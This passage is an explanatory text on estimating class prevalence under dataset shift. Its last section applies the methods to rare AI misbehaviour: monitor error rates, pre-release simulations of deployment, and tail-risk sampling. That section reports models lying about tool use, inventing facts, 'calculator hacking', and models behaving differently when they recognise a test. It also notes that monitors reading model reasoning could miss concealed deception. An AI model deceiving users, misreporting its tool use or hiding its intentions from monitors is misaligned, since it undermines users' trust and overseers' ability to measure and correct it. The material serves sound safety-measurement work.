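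An earlier example split the middle group evenly between two regions, with 30% positives in one and 10% in the other. Suppose three quarters of the group now come from the first region. Neither region's rate has changed, so this is covariate shift, but the rate for the whole group rises from 20% to 25%, and the overall prevalence rises from 8.6% to 9.35%. The histogram of scores is the same as before, so every statistic computed from the scores is too, including their average, which is still 8.6%.

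*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves that when features are reduced to a summary, such as a score or a yes-or-no flag, covariate shift in the features is also covariate shift in the summary for every possible new mix of features only if the summary keeps all the information the features had about the label. A score equal to the true probability of the label given all the features meets this condition, but a flag almost never does.

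Applying the source's shares of positives among flagged and unflagged items to the target can give a wrong estimate. In the three-group example, these shares are 80% and 4.8%. The target has 23% positives and 20% of its items are flagged, so the estimate would be 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 4.8% ≈ 19.9%. This is too low because the middle group makes up more of the unflagged items in the target, which raises the share of positives among them to 8.75%.

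Under label shift, positives and negatives each keep their distribution of features. They therefore also keep their distribution of scores and flags, no matter what information the classifier discards, so an adjusted count can work with flags alone.

Even if the calibration curve stays the same, a new mix of scores makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 labels sampled proportionally from the source, the average of the corrected scores has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points in the source but 1.5 in the target with 23% positives. The error is larger because the high-scoring group is four times as large in the target, while its rate is still estimated from about 50 labels. The source labels provide no information about kinds of items that appear only in the target.

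*Importance weighting* is meant to make better use of the source labels. One version trains a second classifier to tell source items from target items, then gives more weight to the labelled source items that look most like the target.

### Mixture models and expectation-maximisation

An adjusted count uses only the share of items that score above one threshold. Under label shift, the whole histogram of scores can help estimate the prevalence, because it is a mixture of the histograms for positives and negatives, weighted by the prevalence.

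A *mixture model* estimates those two histograms from the source labels and finds the blend that best matches the target. In the three-group example, the low, middle and high groups contain 18.6%, 34.9% and 46.5% of the positives and 85.8%, 13.1% and 1.1% of the negatives. A blend of 30% positives and 70% negatives puts 65.6%, 19.7% and 14.7% of cases in the three groups, which matches the target.

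*Expectation-maximisation*, or EM, gets there by repeatedly updating the scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed it in 2002 as a way to adapt a classifier's scores to a new prevalence, and as Moreo notes, the prevalence was originally only a by-product. It works as follows:

1. Start with scores that are calibrated for the source, whose prevalence is p.
2. Average the scores over the target to get a first estimate, q.
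3. Replace each original score s with the score it would have if the prevalence were q:

   new score = (q / p) × s / [(q / p) × s + ((1 − q) / (1 − p)) × (1 − s)].

4. Average the new scores to get the next q, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until q stops changing.

With the target prevalence at 30%, the successive EM estimates are 17.0%, 22.9%, 26.3%, 28.1% and 29.0%, and they settle at 30%. The final scores of 0.085, 0.53 and 0.95 equal the new true rates, so under label shift EM also recalibrates the scores without any new labels. Under covariate shift, the first average is correct at 23%, but each further step makes the estimate worse, raising it until it reaches 51%.

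EM depends on good calibration in the source. The distorted scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95 are all above the source prevalence of 8.6%, so every item counts as evidence for a higher prevalence and EM's estimate rises to 100%. An adjusted count from the same scores still gives 30%, because it uses the scores only to identify which items are in the high group.

The same weakness appears in Moreo's experiments. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, is known for badly calibrated probabilities. When Moreo used it on ten datasets with label shift, EM's estimates were off by 15 percentage points on average. An *adjusted average*, which corrects the mean score in the way an adjusted count corrects the flagged share, was off by 8.5 points.

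Mixture models can also lose accuracy, depending on how the scores are binned. Igiraneza and colleagues shifted all of a classifier's scores upwards without changing their order. Methods with equal-width bins became less accurate as the shift grew, because most scores fell into the same few bins, but their own method with eight equal-count bins was unaffected. On real data, including a test of whether HIV strains resist particular antibodies, their method usually gave narrower intervals than EM, but EM's point estimates were as good or slightly better in several cases.

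### Which came first, the text or the label?

Card and Smith suggest choosing between the two assumptions by asking how the labels arise, which can be done before seeing any target labels. Some labels, such as the identity of an author, exist before the text and influence it. Card and Smith call these *intrinsic* labels, and label shift is plausible for them. *Extrinsic* labels are reactions to a text that already exists, such as an annotator's judgement that a post is hate speech. If annotators respond only to the text, the same text will have the same chance of a positive label in any population, which is the covariate shift assumption.

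The same type of text can have either kind of label, depending on the question. A reviewer decides whether to recommend a product before writing the review, but other shoppers judge whether the review is helpful after reading it. Many diagnoses are like intrinsic labels, because a disease causes its symptoms.

Card and Smith tested this on four datasets. In each, they trained classifiers on texts from one period and estimated proportions in a later one.

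| Dataset | What the label records | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Media Frames Corpus | Whether annotators found a given angle, such as economics or morality, in a news article | Text |
| Amazon | Whether readers found a review helpful | Text |
| Yelp | Which of two cities a review came from | Label |
| Twitter | Whether the writer used a positive or a negative emoticon, which the researchers then removed | Label |

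In every setting, plain counting did worse on average than assuming that the proportions had not changed since the training period. With only 500 training labels, averaging the probabilities of an ordinarily tuned model also did no better than that assumption.

On the two datasets where the text came first, taking the mean predicted probability from a model chosen for its calibration on held-out texts worked best on average. Its advantage was clearest for news articles, where with 500 labels it was significantly better than every alternative except Platt scaling. The adjusted count did worse on average than the plain count it was meant to correct. Importance weighting was mediocre, perhaps because it doesn't address miscalibration.

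In the datasets where the label came first, no method was clearly best. The adjusted count did poorly with 500 labels, and with 4,000 it did better than plain counting but not clearly better than the other methods. Card and Smith suspect that label shift may not have held even in these datasets. The proportions also changed little from one period to the next, so the adjusted count had little bias to remove.

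To see what a large change would do, they deleted positive or negative tweets at random from one day's data. The adjusted count then did far better than averaging. But random deletion guarantees label shift, because it changes the proportions of positives and negatives without changing what the tweets in each class look like. Most research on these methods relies on tests of this kind. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* traces the practice back to Forman, and *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) also observes that other kinds of shift have received much less attention. A good result on such a test shows that a method can handle label shift, but it doesn't show that a user's data will have that kind of shift.

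In their last experiment, Card and Smith simulated a case where the target population can be labelled after all. They labelled a random sample of it and compared two estimates of prevalence, the share of positives in the sample and the average prediction of a model trained on the same labels. The share of positives was more accurate at every sample size, even though they gave the model the correct form and the right amount of regularisation. Learning how thousands of words relate to a label is much harder than estimating one proportion.

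This is consistent with the advantage of the difference estimator in the previous section, where a trained classifier already existed and all the new labels went into correcting it. Card and Smith instead trained their model entirely on the new labels and didn't correct its average afterwards.

### Comparisons under both shifts

Moreo compared a wider range of methods in 2025. The covariate shift tests used film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. Moreo trained classifiers on one source and tested them on mixtures with a growing share of reviews from another. For label shift, Moreo used ten other datasets and set the prevalence at random.

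The ranking of methods under covariate shift was almost the reverse of the ranking under label shift. Under covariate shift, TransCal, which recalibrates the scores with importance weights, did best. Averaging also did well, but the adjusted average, EM and a modern mixture method did worse than plain counting. Under label shift, those three methods ranked highest, with the mixture method first, and TransCal ranked last of 13.

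The covariate shift results don't show how well averaging tracks a real change in prevalence. All three collections of reviews were half positive and half negative, so the prevalence barely changed from source to target. Always answering 50% would have been off by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, because of chance differences between test samples, and averaging did worse than that in most of the tests. The experiment does show that label-shift methods can estimate a change in prevalence where there is none.

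One method, DoC, did fairly well under both shifts. It measures how a classifier's confidence changes across many practice samples and learns a correction from them. But Moreo built those samples to imitate the type of shift in each test, and acknowledges that this may have given DoC an advantage. González and colleagues had earlier found no method that worked well under every type of shift they simulated.

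Newer work mostly refines methods for one type of shift at a time. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports lower errors than EM on two standard image datasets under label shift. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) adapts mixture methods to networks, where the task might be to estimate opinions across a whole population from labels collected in one part of it.

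### Discrimination protects against the wrong assumption

The damage from a wrong assumption depends on how well the classifier separates positives from negatives. Under label shift, the average of scores that were calibrated for the source changes by

change in prevalence × (average score of positives − average score of negatives).

In the three-group example, positives have an average score of 0.446 and negatives 0.052, so the second factor is 0.39. The prevalence rises by 21.4 points, but the average score rises by only 0.39 × 21.4 = 8.4 points, from 8.6% to 17.0%.

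For calibrated scores, this factor equals the Brier skill score, which was also 39%. If the classifier has no skill, its average score always equals the old prevalence, while with perfect skill the average follows the whole change and is correct under either shift. The adjusted count also improves as skill rises, because Youden's J approaches 1 and the adjustment shrinks.

Wu and Resnick simulated a source and a target population of 20,000 items each, labelled up to 2,000 source items, and applied both averaging and a mixture model to the target. They kept the score distributions for positives and negatives the same in both populations in half of the simulations, as under label shift, and kept the calibration curve the same in the other half.

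| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence in the target | Mixture model | Averaging |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scores of positives and of negatives | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores of positives and of negatives | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

With the right assumption, even the weak classifier gave an accurate estimate. With the wrong one, it was off by 36 points in one case and 65 in the other, while the strong classifier was never off by more than 8. (The settings printed for the weak classifier in the second row would give an average of about 33%, not 23.9%, so the simulated classifier was probably weaker than described. The estimate would be far too low in either case.)

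Averaging understates changes in prevalence because its estimate can never leave the range of the calibration curve. In the last row, the curve runs only from about 27% to 38%, so the estimate for any target population must fall between those limits. A mixture model has the opposite problem and exaggerates change. When positives and negatives have nearly the same scores, it takes a large change in their proportions to explain even a small change in the histogram, so the estimate can reach 0% or 100%.

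Better discrimination also narrows the confidence interval for prevalence when the label shift assumption holds. In *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, Tasche (2019) simulated label shift with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.96 and found shorter intervals at the higher AUC. Among the methods tested, the adjusted count gave the longest intervals, and the adjusted average and maximum likelihood (which EM computes) gave the shortest.

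Researchers disagree about how much the classifier matters. Forman argued in 2008 that a good correction lets researchers use a much less accurate classifier, and Igiraneza and colleagues cite a more recent study by Schumacher and colleagues in which stronger classifiers did little to reduce the error. Igiraneza and colleagues found a clear benefit themselves, and note that the other study did not look at intervals. Tests in which label shift holds exactly also can't measure how much a stronger classifier protects against that assumption being wrong, which is the largest benefit in Wu and Resnick's results.

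### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick faced this choice in their study of toxic comments, because they wanted an estimate for each week of 2022 but had labels only for comments from August 2021. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. Averaging the Perspective API's scores without calibration gave much higher figures for all three platforms.

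Two methods of calculating the weekly estimates, one with a stable calibration curve and one with a mixture model, gave results that differed by much more than the sampling error. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X had more toxic comments than Reddit according to the first method and fewer according to the second. A published interval that covered only sampling error would have hidden this difference.

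A stable calibration curve is the more natural assumption here, since readers decide whether a comment is toxic after reading it. A change to the Perspective API in May 2022, which lowered its scores, provided further evidence. Wu and Resnick rescored their labelled comments with the new version and fitted a new curve to the old labels. The calibrated averages then stayed close to their earlier levels, slightly higher on Reddit and YouTube and slightly lower on Twitter/X. The mixture model's estimates fell sharply, as did the uncalibrated averages. The software change probably caused these falls, since toxicity itself is unlikely to have dropped so much in the same week.

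Anyone who uses a classifier run by another company can prepare for changes to it by keeping the text of the labelled items as well as their scores. Rescoring a small, fixed set of items every week would also reveal a change quickly.

### Checking the assumption

The best check is a small labelled sample from the target population. In the three-group example with label shift to 30%, a random sample of 100 items would contain about 30 positives, but its scores would add up to about 17. That gap of about 13 percentage points has a standard error of 3.4 points, so 100 labels would usually be enough to show that the average score is too low.

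Those 100 labels from the target population would also be enough to correct it. The difference estimator has the same standard error of 3.4 points and needs no assumption about the type of shift. The adjusted count, using error rates from 1,000 source labels, has a slightly larger standard error of 3.6 points, even if label shift holds exactly.

When there are many targets, such as 52 weeks of comments, labelling each one may cost too much. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a sample from one target to find out which property stayed stable, then assuming it is also stable in similar targets. Averaging is appropriate if the share of positives at each score has stayed the same, and a label-shift method is appropriate if the true and false positive rates have stayed the same. In the three-group example, label shift raises the share of positives in the middle group from 20% to 53% but leaves the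 true positive rate at 46.5%. The new mix of groups leaves the middle group's share at 20% but raises the true positive rate to 70%.

Comparing AUCs is another way to test for label shift. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, notes that label shift can't change the AUC, so a different AUC in the target population rules it out. An unchanged AUC does not prove label shift, and a change in AUC can be hard to detect. In the three-group example, the new mix raises the AUC only from 0.864 to 0.898.

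When no target labels are available, Wu and Resnick recommend comparing two independent classifiers. Each classifier produces one estimate by averaging and another by a label-shift method. The method whose estimates agree across the two classifiers is more likely to have the right assumption. The table compares the classifier that separates all three groups with the second classifier from the previous section, which gives the middle and high groups the same score of 0.35. For the adjusted counts, the first classifier flags the high group, and the second flags the middle and high groups.

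| Target | Averages from the two classifiers | Adjusted counts from the two classifiers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label shift, true prevalence 30% | 17.0% and 13.3% | 30.0% and 30.0% |
| New mix of groups, true prevalence 23% | 23.0% and 18.5% | 41.6% and 53.3% |

The adjusted counts agree exactly under label shift but differ by almost 12 points under the new mix. The averages differ by less than 5 points under the new mix. They differ because the second classifier's scores don't reflect that the high group has grown faster than the middle one. Using two thresholds on one classifier provides the same check on the adjusted count, because flagging the middle and high groups gives 53.3% with either classifier.

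Agreement between two classifiers is weaker evidence for an averaged estimate than for an adjusted count. Two classifiers with little skill will both give averages close to the source prevalence, so they will agree however much the population has changed. Agreement is more informative if at least one classifier discriminates well and the two were trained on different data, which makes them less likely to share mistakes.

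If the check is inconclusive and collecting new labels is impossible, publishing the estimates from both assumptions is more honest than choosing one. The true prevalence can still lie outside the range between them, as with the two regions, where the prevalence rose while every score stayed the same.

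## Estimating how often rare behaviour occurs in AI systems

Suppose an AI system does something in one of every 10,000 conversations, and its developer wants to estimate that rate. A random sample of 1,000 conversations will usually contain no examples, so developers use automatic monitors to search many more. When the behaviour is this rare, monitor errors that would be harmless for a more common behaviour can be larger than the prevalence itself.

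### How small errors become decisive

Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations, of which 100 contain the behaviour. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99.9%, which would be excellent for most purposes. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900. The flagged share is 0.109%, about 11 times the true prevalence of 0.01%, and about one flag in 12 is correct.

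The adjusted count removes this bias if the error rates are exactly right. But it subtracts about 1,000 false positives from 1,090 flags to recover the 90 real cases, so a tiny error in the assumed specificity greatly changes the estimate.

| Specificity the team believes | Corrected estimate |
|---:|---:|
| 99.89% | −0.1 in 10,000 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 99.91% | 2.1 in 10,000 |

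In the three-group example, the same mistake of 0.01 percentage points would move the estimate only from 8.6% to 8.58% or 8.62%.

Measuring the monitor's specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about 100,000 labelled negatives, and the 95% interval for the prevalence would still run from below zero to about 3 in 10,000. Reducing the standard error of the prevalence estimate to a tenth of the prevalence would take more than 12 million labelled negatives. A simple random sample would achieve the same precision with about a million labels and no monitor.

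False positives also hide changes over time. If the behaviour became half as common, the number of flags would fall by only 4%, from 1,090 to 1,045. If the behaviour stayed equally common but specificity fell from 99.90% to 99.89%, there would be about 100 more flags, and the behaviour would seem to have doubled.

Averaging scores is just as fragile. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.01%. A language model that states its probabilities in whole percentages can't give a score that low, and if it gives every ordinary conversation 1%, the average will be about 100 times the true prevalence. Recalibration could fix this, but checking the average to within about 10% would take roughly 400 positives, and finding that many would mean labelling about four million randomly sampled conversations.

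### OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users

The best-known estimates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
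| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change substantially as its definitions and methods improved. In a footnote, it explained that detecting a useful share of real cases means accepting some false positives. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

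OpenAI did not publish the information needed to judge how much this matters for its own figures. It gave no sample size, error rates for the detection system or uncertainty interval, and it did not say whether it had corrected the shares for false positives. It reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, but this doesn't measure how well the system detects distress.

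If 0.07% is the share of users the system flagged, wrongly flagging 0.035% of all users would make half of those flags false. Missed cases would lower the estimate, so the true share could also be higher than 0.07%.

Counting users instead of messages can raise the false positive rate. Suppose the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a person counts as positive if the system flags any of their messages that week. Among people who send 50 messages a week, it would wrongly flag about 0.05%. The error rate per message is only a tenth of the published share of messages, but it could account for most of the published share of users. OpenAI did not explain how it got from messages to users, so it is unclear whether its estimate has this problem.

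The Australian Psychological Society multiplied the shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, which gave 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The multiplication makes the estimates look more precise than they are. If the true share for psychosis and mania were a third of the estimate or three times it, the number would be about 190,000 or 1.7 million.

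OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. The old shares would now imply at least 630,000 and 1.35 million people, but the users, the product and the measurements have changed, so there is little reason to assume that the shares stayed the same.

Readers can also mistake test results for prevalence. OpenAI assembled a test set of more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, deliberately choosing ones likely to produce bad responses. Its automatic evaluation rated 27% of an earlier GPT-5 model's responses as acceptable, compared with 92% for its replacement. In an addendum to the model's system card, the document that describes its safety tests, OpenAI noted that the error rates do not represent average use. Multiplying the share of messages about psychosis or mania by the earlier model's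 73% failure rate would therefore not show how many users received a bad response.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

In 2026, OpenAI published rates of misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, along with a method for predicting them before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
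2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a language-model judge, which the researchers call a *grader*, decide whether the response shows a particular kind of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of responses that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Using real conversations also makes the model less likely to recognise a test and behave differently. When asked whether conversations came from a test, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all of those from conventional tests.

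The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before its release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the methods it was comparing with the simulation. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better.

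The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about its use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
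| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Three of these rows cover the same subjects as OpenAI's 2025 estimates, but they count the model's failures rather than users in distress, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show whether distress became more or less common.

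OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied. For a measured rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. This is good accuracy for such rare behaviour, but a few forecasts were much worse. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times as common as forecast.

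The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a slightly higher average error than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although its error was lower for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours, and excluding just one, invented facts, would have reversed the result. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of these.

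The simulation also predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual tests. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

Forecasts can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, the problem of a changing population from the previous section. To measure this, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't know in advance what users will ask.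 This finding may not hold for a model with very different abilities, which could attract new uses.

### What the grader can and cannot confirm

Williams and colleagues' method is a form of counting. They use "rate calibration" for how close the forecast rates were to the rates measured later, whereas calibration as defined here concerns the scores of individual items.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so comparing them can't reveal errors that affect both. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 10 responses in every 100,000. If the true rates per 100,000 were 1 in the simulation and 3 after release, the measured rates would be about 11 and 13. The forecast would seem off by a factor of only about 1.2, although the true rates differ by a factor of 3. The grader in this study was GPT-5 Thinking, with instructions that OpenAI had already validated for earlier system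 cards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements may still be imperfect.

A developer who only wants to know whether a new model is better or worse than the old one can tolerate a grader with constant errors, because these rarely change which model looks better. To estimate the actual prevalence, the developer needs human labels for a sample of the responses, including some the grader did not flag.

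The grader also uses the model's written reasoning to detect deception and similar behaviour. If future models reveal less of their intentions in that reasoning, the grader will miss more cases, and the measured rate may fall even if behaviour has not improved.

### How rare is too rare for simulation

Sample size also limits what the method can measure. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a random sample of 200,000 responses would contain only one case on average, but a system that answers a billion messages a day would still produce about 5,000 cases daily.

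The limit is higher for behaviour nobody has thought to look for. The researchers assumed that their search for new problems would find anything that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 conversations. To be confident of seeing ten cases, they needed an expected number of about 20, or a rate of one in 35,000. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, which rules out only kinds more common than that, and only if the search was as thorough as they assumed.

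These rates also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. Rates could be higher or lower in the conversations they left out.

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With an error of that size, researchers can separate common problems from rare ones, but often can't tell whether a new model is slightly better than the last.

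### A monitor that flagged nothing

A low count can also mean that the monitor doesn't work. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality check flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, but a person who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across the study's tests, common problems included adding items to a customer's order by mistake and failing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it.

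The adjusted count can't correct this. If the monitor flags nothing in the sample, the numerator is the negative of the false positive rate, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity is. If the monitor never flags any input at all, its true and false positive rates are both zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

If a monitor's sensitivity is known, finding no flags can still provide an upper limit on the share of defective conversations. When 100 conversations produce no flags, the 95% upper limit for the flagged share is about 3%. If the monitor caught 20% of defective conversations, no more than about 15% of conversations could be defective. But this monitor had caught none of the 23 known defects, a failure that only human review could have revealed. Its sensitivity could therefore be zero, in which case there is no upper limit.

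This happened because the check that decided whether a conversation passed ignored the system's language-model judge. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge described a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations in a larger set. People could have checked a sample of conversations with and without these notes and used the results to estimate how common defects were.

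The study does not provide that estimate, because it counted distinct defects (23) rather than defective conversations. The test conversations also concentrated on difficult situations, and a single analyst reviewed this batch. In a separate check, two people read the same 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9, so even careful readers miss some defects.

A monitor that flags some cases can be almost as uninformative as one that flags none if its error rates are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a monitor flags 10% of cases, and its sensitivity is between 18% and 22% and its specificity between 95% and 100%, the true prevalence could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

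### Labelling more of the likely positives

Sampling by score, as described earlier for hold-out labels, works better at low prevalence because it does not require knowing the monitor's error rates.

Return to the million conversations with 100 positives, and suppose there is money for 10,000 labels. A random sample would contain one positive on average. Instead, the team could label all 1,090 flagged conversations and a random 8,910 of the 998,910 others. Each label in the unflagged sample then represents 112 conversations, so the estimate is

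prevalence = (positives among the flagged + 112 × positives in the unflagged sample) / 1,000,000.

This estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is about 33% of the true prevalence, compared with 100% for a random sample of the same size. Random sampling would need about 90,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

The remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the ten positives that the monitor missed. There is a 91% chance that the unflagged sample contains none of them, in which case the estimate is 0.9 in 10,000. If it contains one, the estimate rises to 2.0 in 10,000. A standard error calculated from a sample with no missed positives would be zero, which is wrong. When n random items contain no positives, a simple 95% upper limit for the rate of positives is 3 / n. Here, that allows up to 336 missed positives, so the prevalence could be from 0.9 to 4.3 in 10,000.

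A monitor that gives scores can allow a more precise estimate than one that gives only flags. Suppose eight of the ten missed positives are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. If the team labels 4,000 of these and 4,910 of the other unflagged conversations, the standard error falls from 33% to about 20% of the prevalence. But fewer low-scoring conversations are now labelled, so the upper limit rises to about 7 in 10,000 if none of those 4,910 is positive. Concentrating labels on high scores makes the estimate more precise if the scores rank conversations well, but gives less protection if they don't.

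Label errors matter much more in the unflagged sample. A single false positive there would add 112 conversations to the estimate, which is more than the true total, so a second person should check every positive in that sample and some of the negatives.

Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future versions of their simulation. They would choose conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correct for the unequal selection.

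### Making rare events more common

Researchers can also alter a language model to produce more examples of the rare behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this with *importance sampling*. The researchers collect responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

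For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful response to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model does so once in ten. If each harmful response is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it gets a weight of 0.001. In 500 attempts, the altered model would give about 50 harmful responses, so the estimated rate for the original model would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced none in 500 attempts.

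In practice, weights vary between responses, and a few very large ones can make an estimate unreliable, so the altered model must not differ too much from the original. In tests on open models, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

Each of these estimates applies to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Estimating prevalence in real use would therefore require averaging over a representative sample of users' prompts. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers often don't have.

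*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs using only the model's responses. The method splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long response, researchers could find the length that one response in ten exceeds, generate more prompts that lead to responses above that length, and find the length that a tenth of those responses exceed. After four such steps, the probability that a response exceeds the last length found is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

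This works only for behaviour that comes in degrees, because each step requires measuring how close a response is to the extreme. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities are meant for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating prevalence in real use.

Neither method corrects a judge's mistakes. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, importance sampling will converge on the share of responses the judge flags, which is about 11 times the true rate. Eshra and colleagues avoid this problem by studying length and repetition, which a computer can measure exactly, but most harmful behaviour has no such measure.

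### Reporting a rare rate

An estimate of how often a rare behaviour occurs should include the number of positives it is based on. A rate of 1.5 in 100,000 could mean three cases in 200,000 responses or 300 in 20 million. The 95% interval is about 0.3 to 4.4 in 100,000 with three cases, and about 1.3 to 1.7 in 100,000 with 300.

Relative error is more informative than absolute error at these rates, so Williams and colleagues report errors as factors. A factor is undefined when there are no cases, so they add half a case to each count and one to the number of responses. Zero cases in 200,000 responses then becomes a rate of 0.25 in 100,000. This adjusted rate is convenient for comparing forecasts, but readers who want to know how common the behaviour could be need the upper limit of 1.5 in 100,000.

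If the estimate depends on a monitor's specificity, the report should show how it changes across the specificities consistent with the labels. For the monitor at the start of this section, specificities between 99.89% and 99.91% would give estimates from −0.1 to 2.1 in 10,000. A negative estimate is worth reporting as calculated, next to its upper limit. Replacing it with zero would make the behaviour seem absent, and doing this every week would make the average of the weekly estimates too high.
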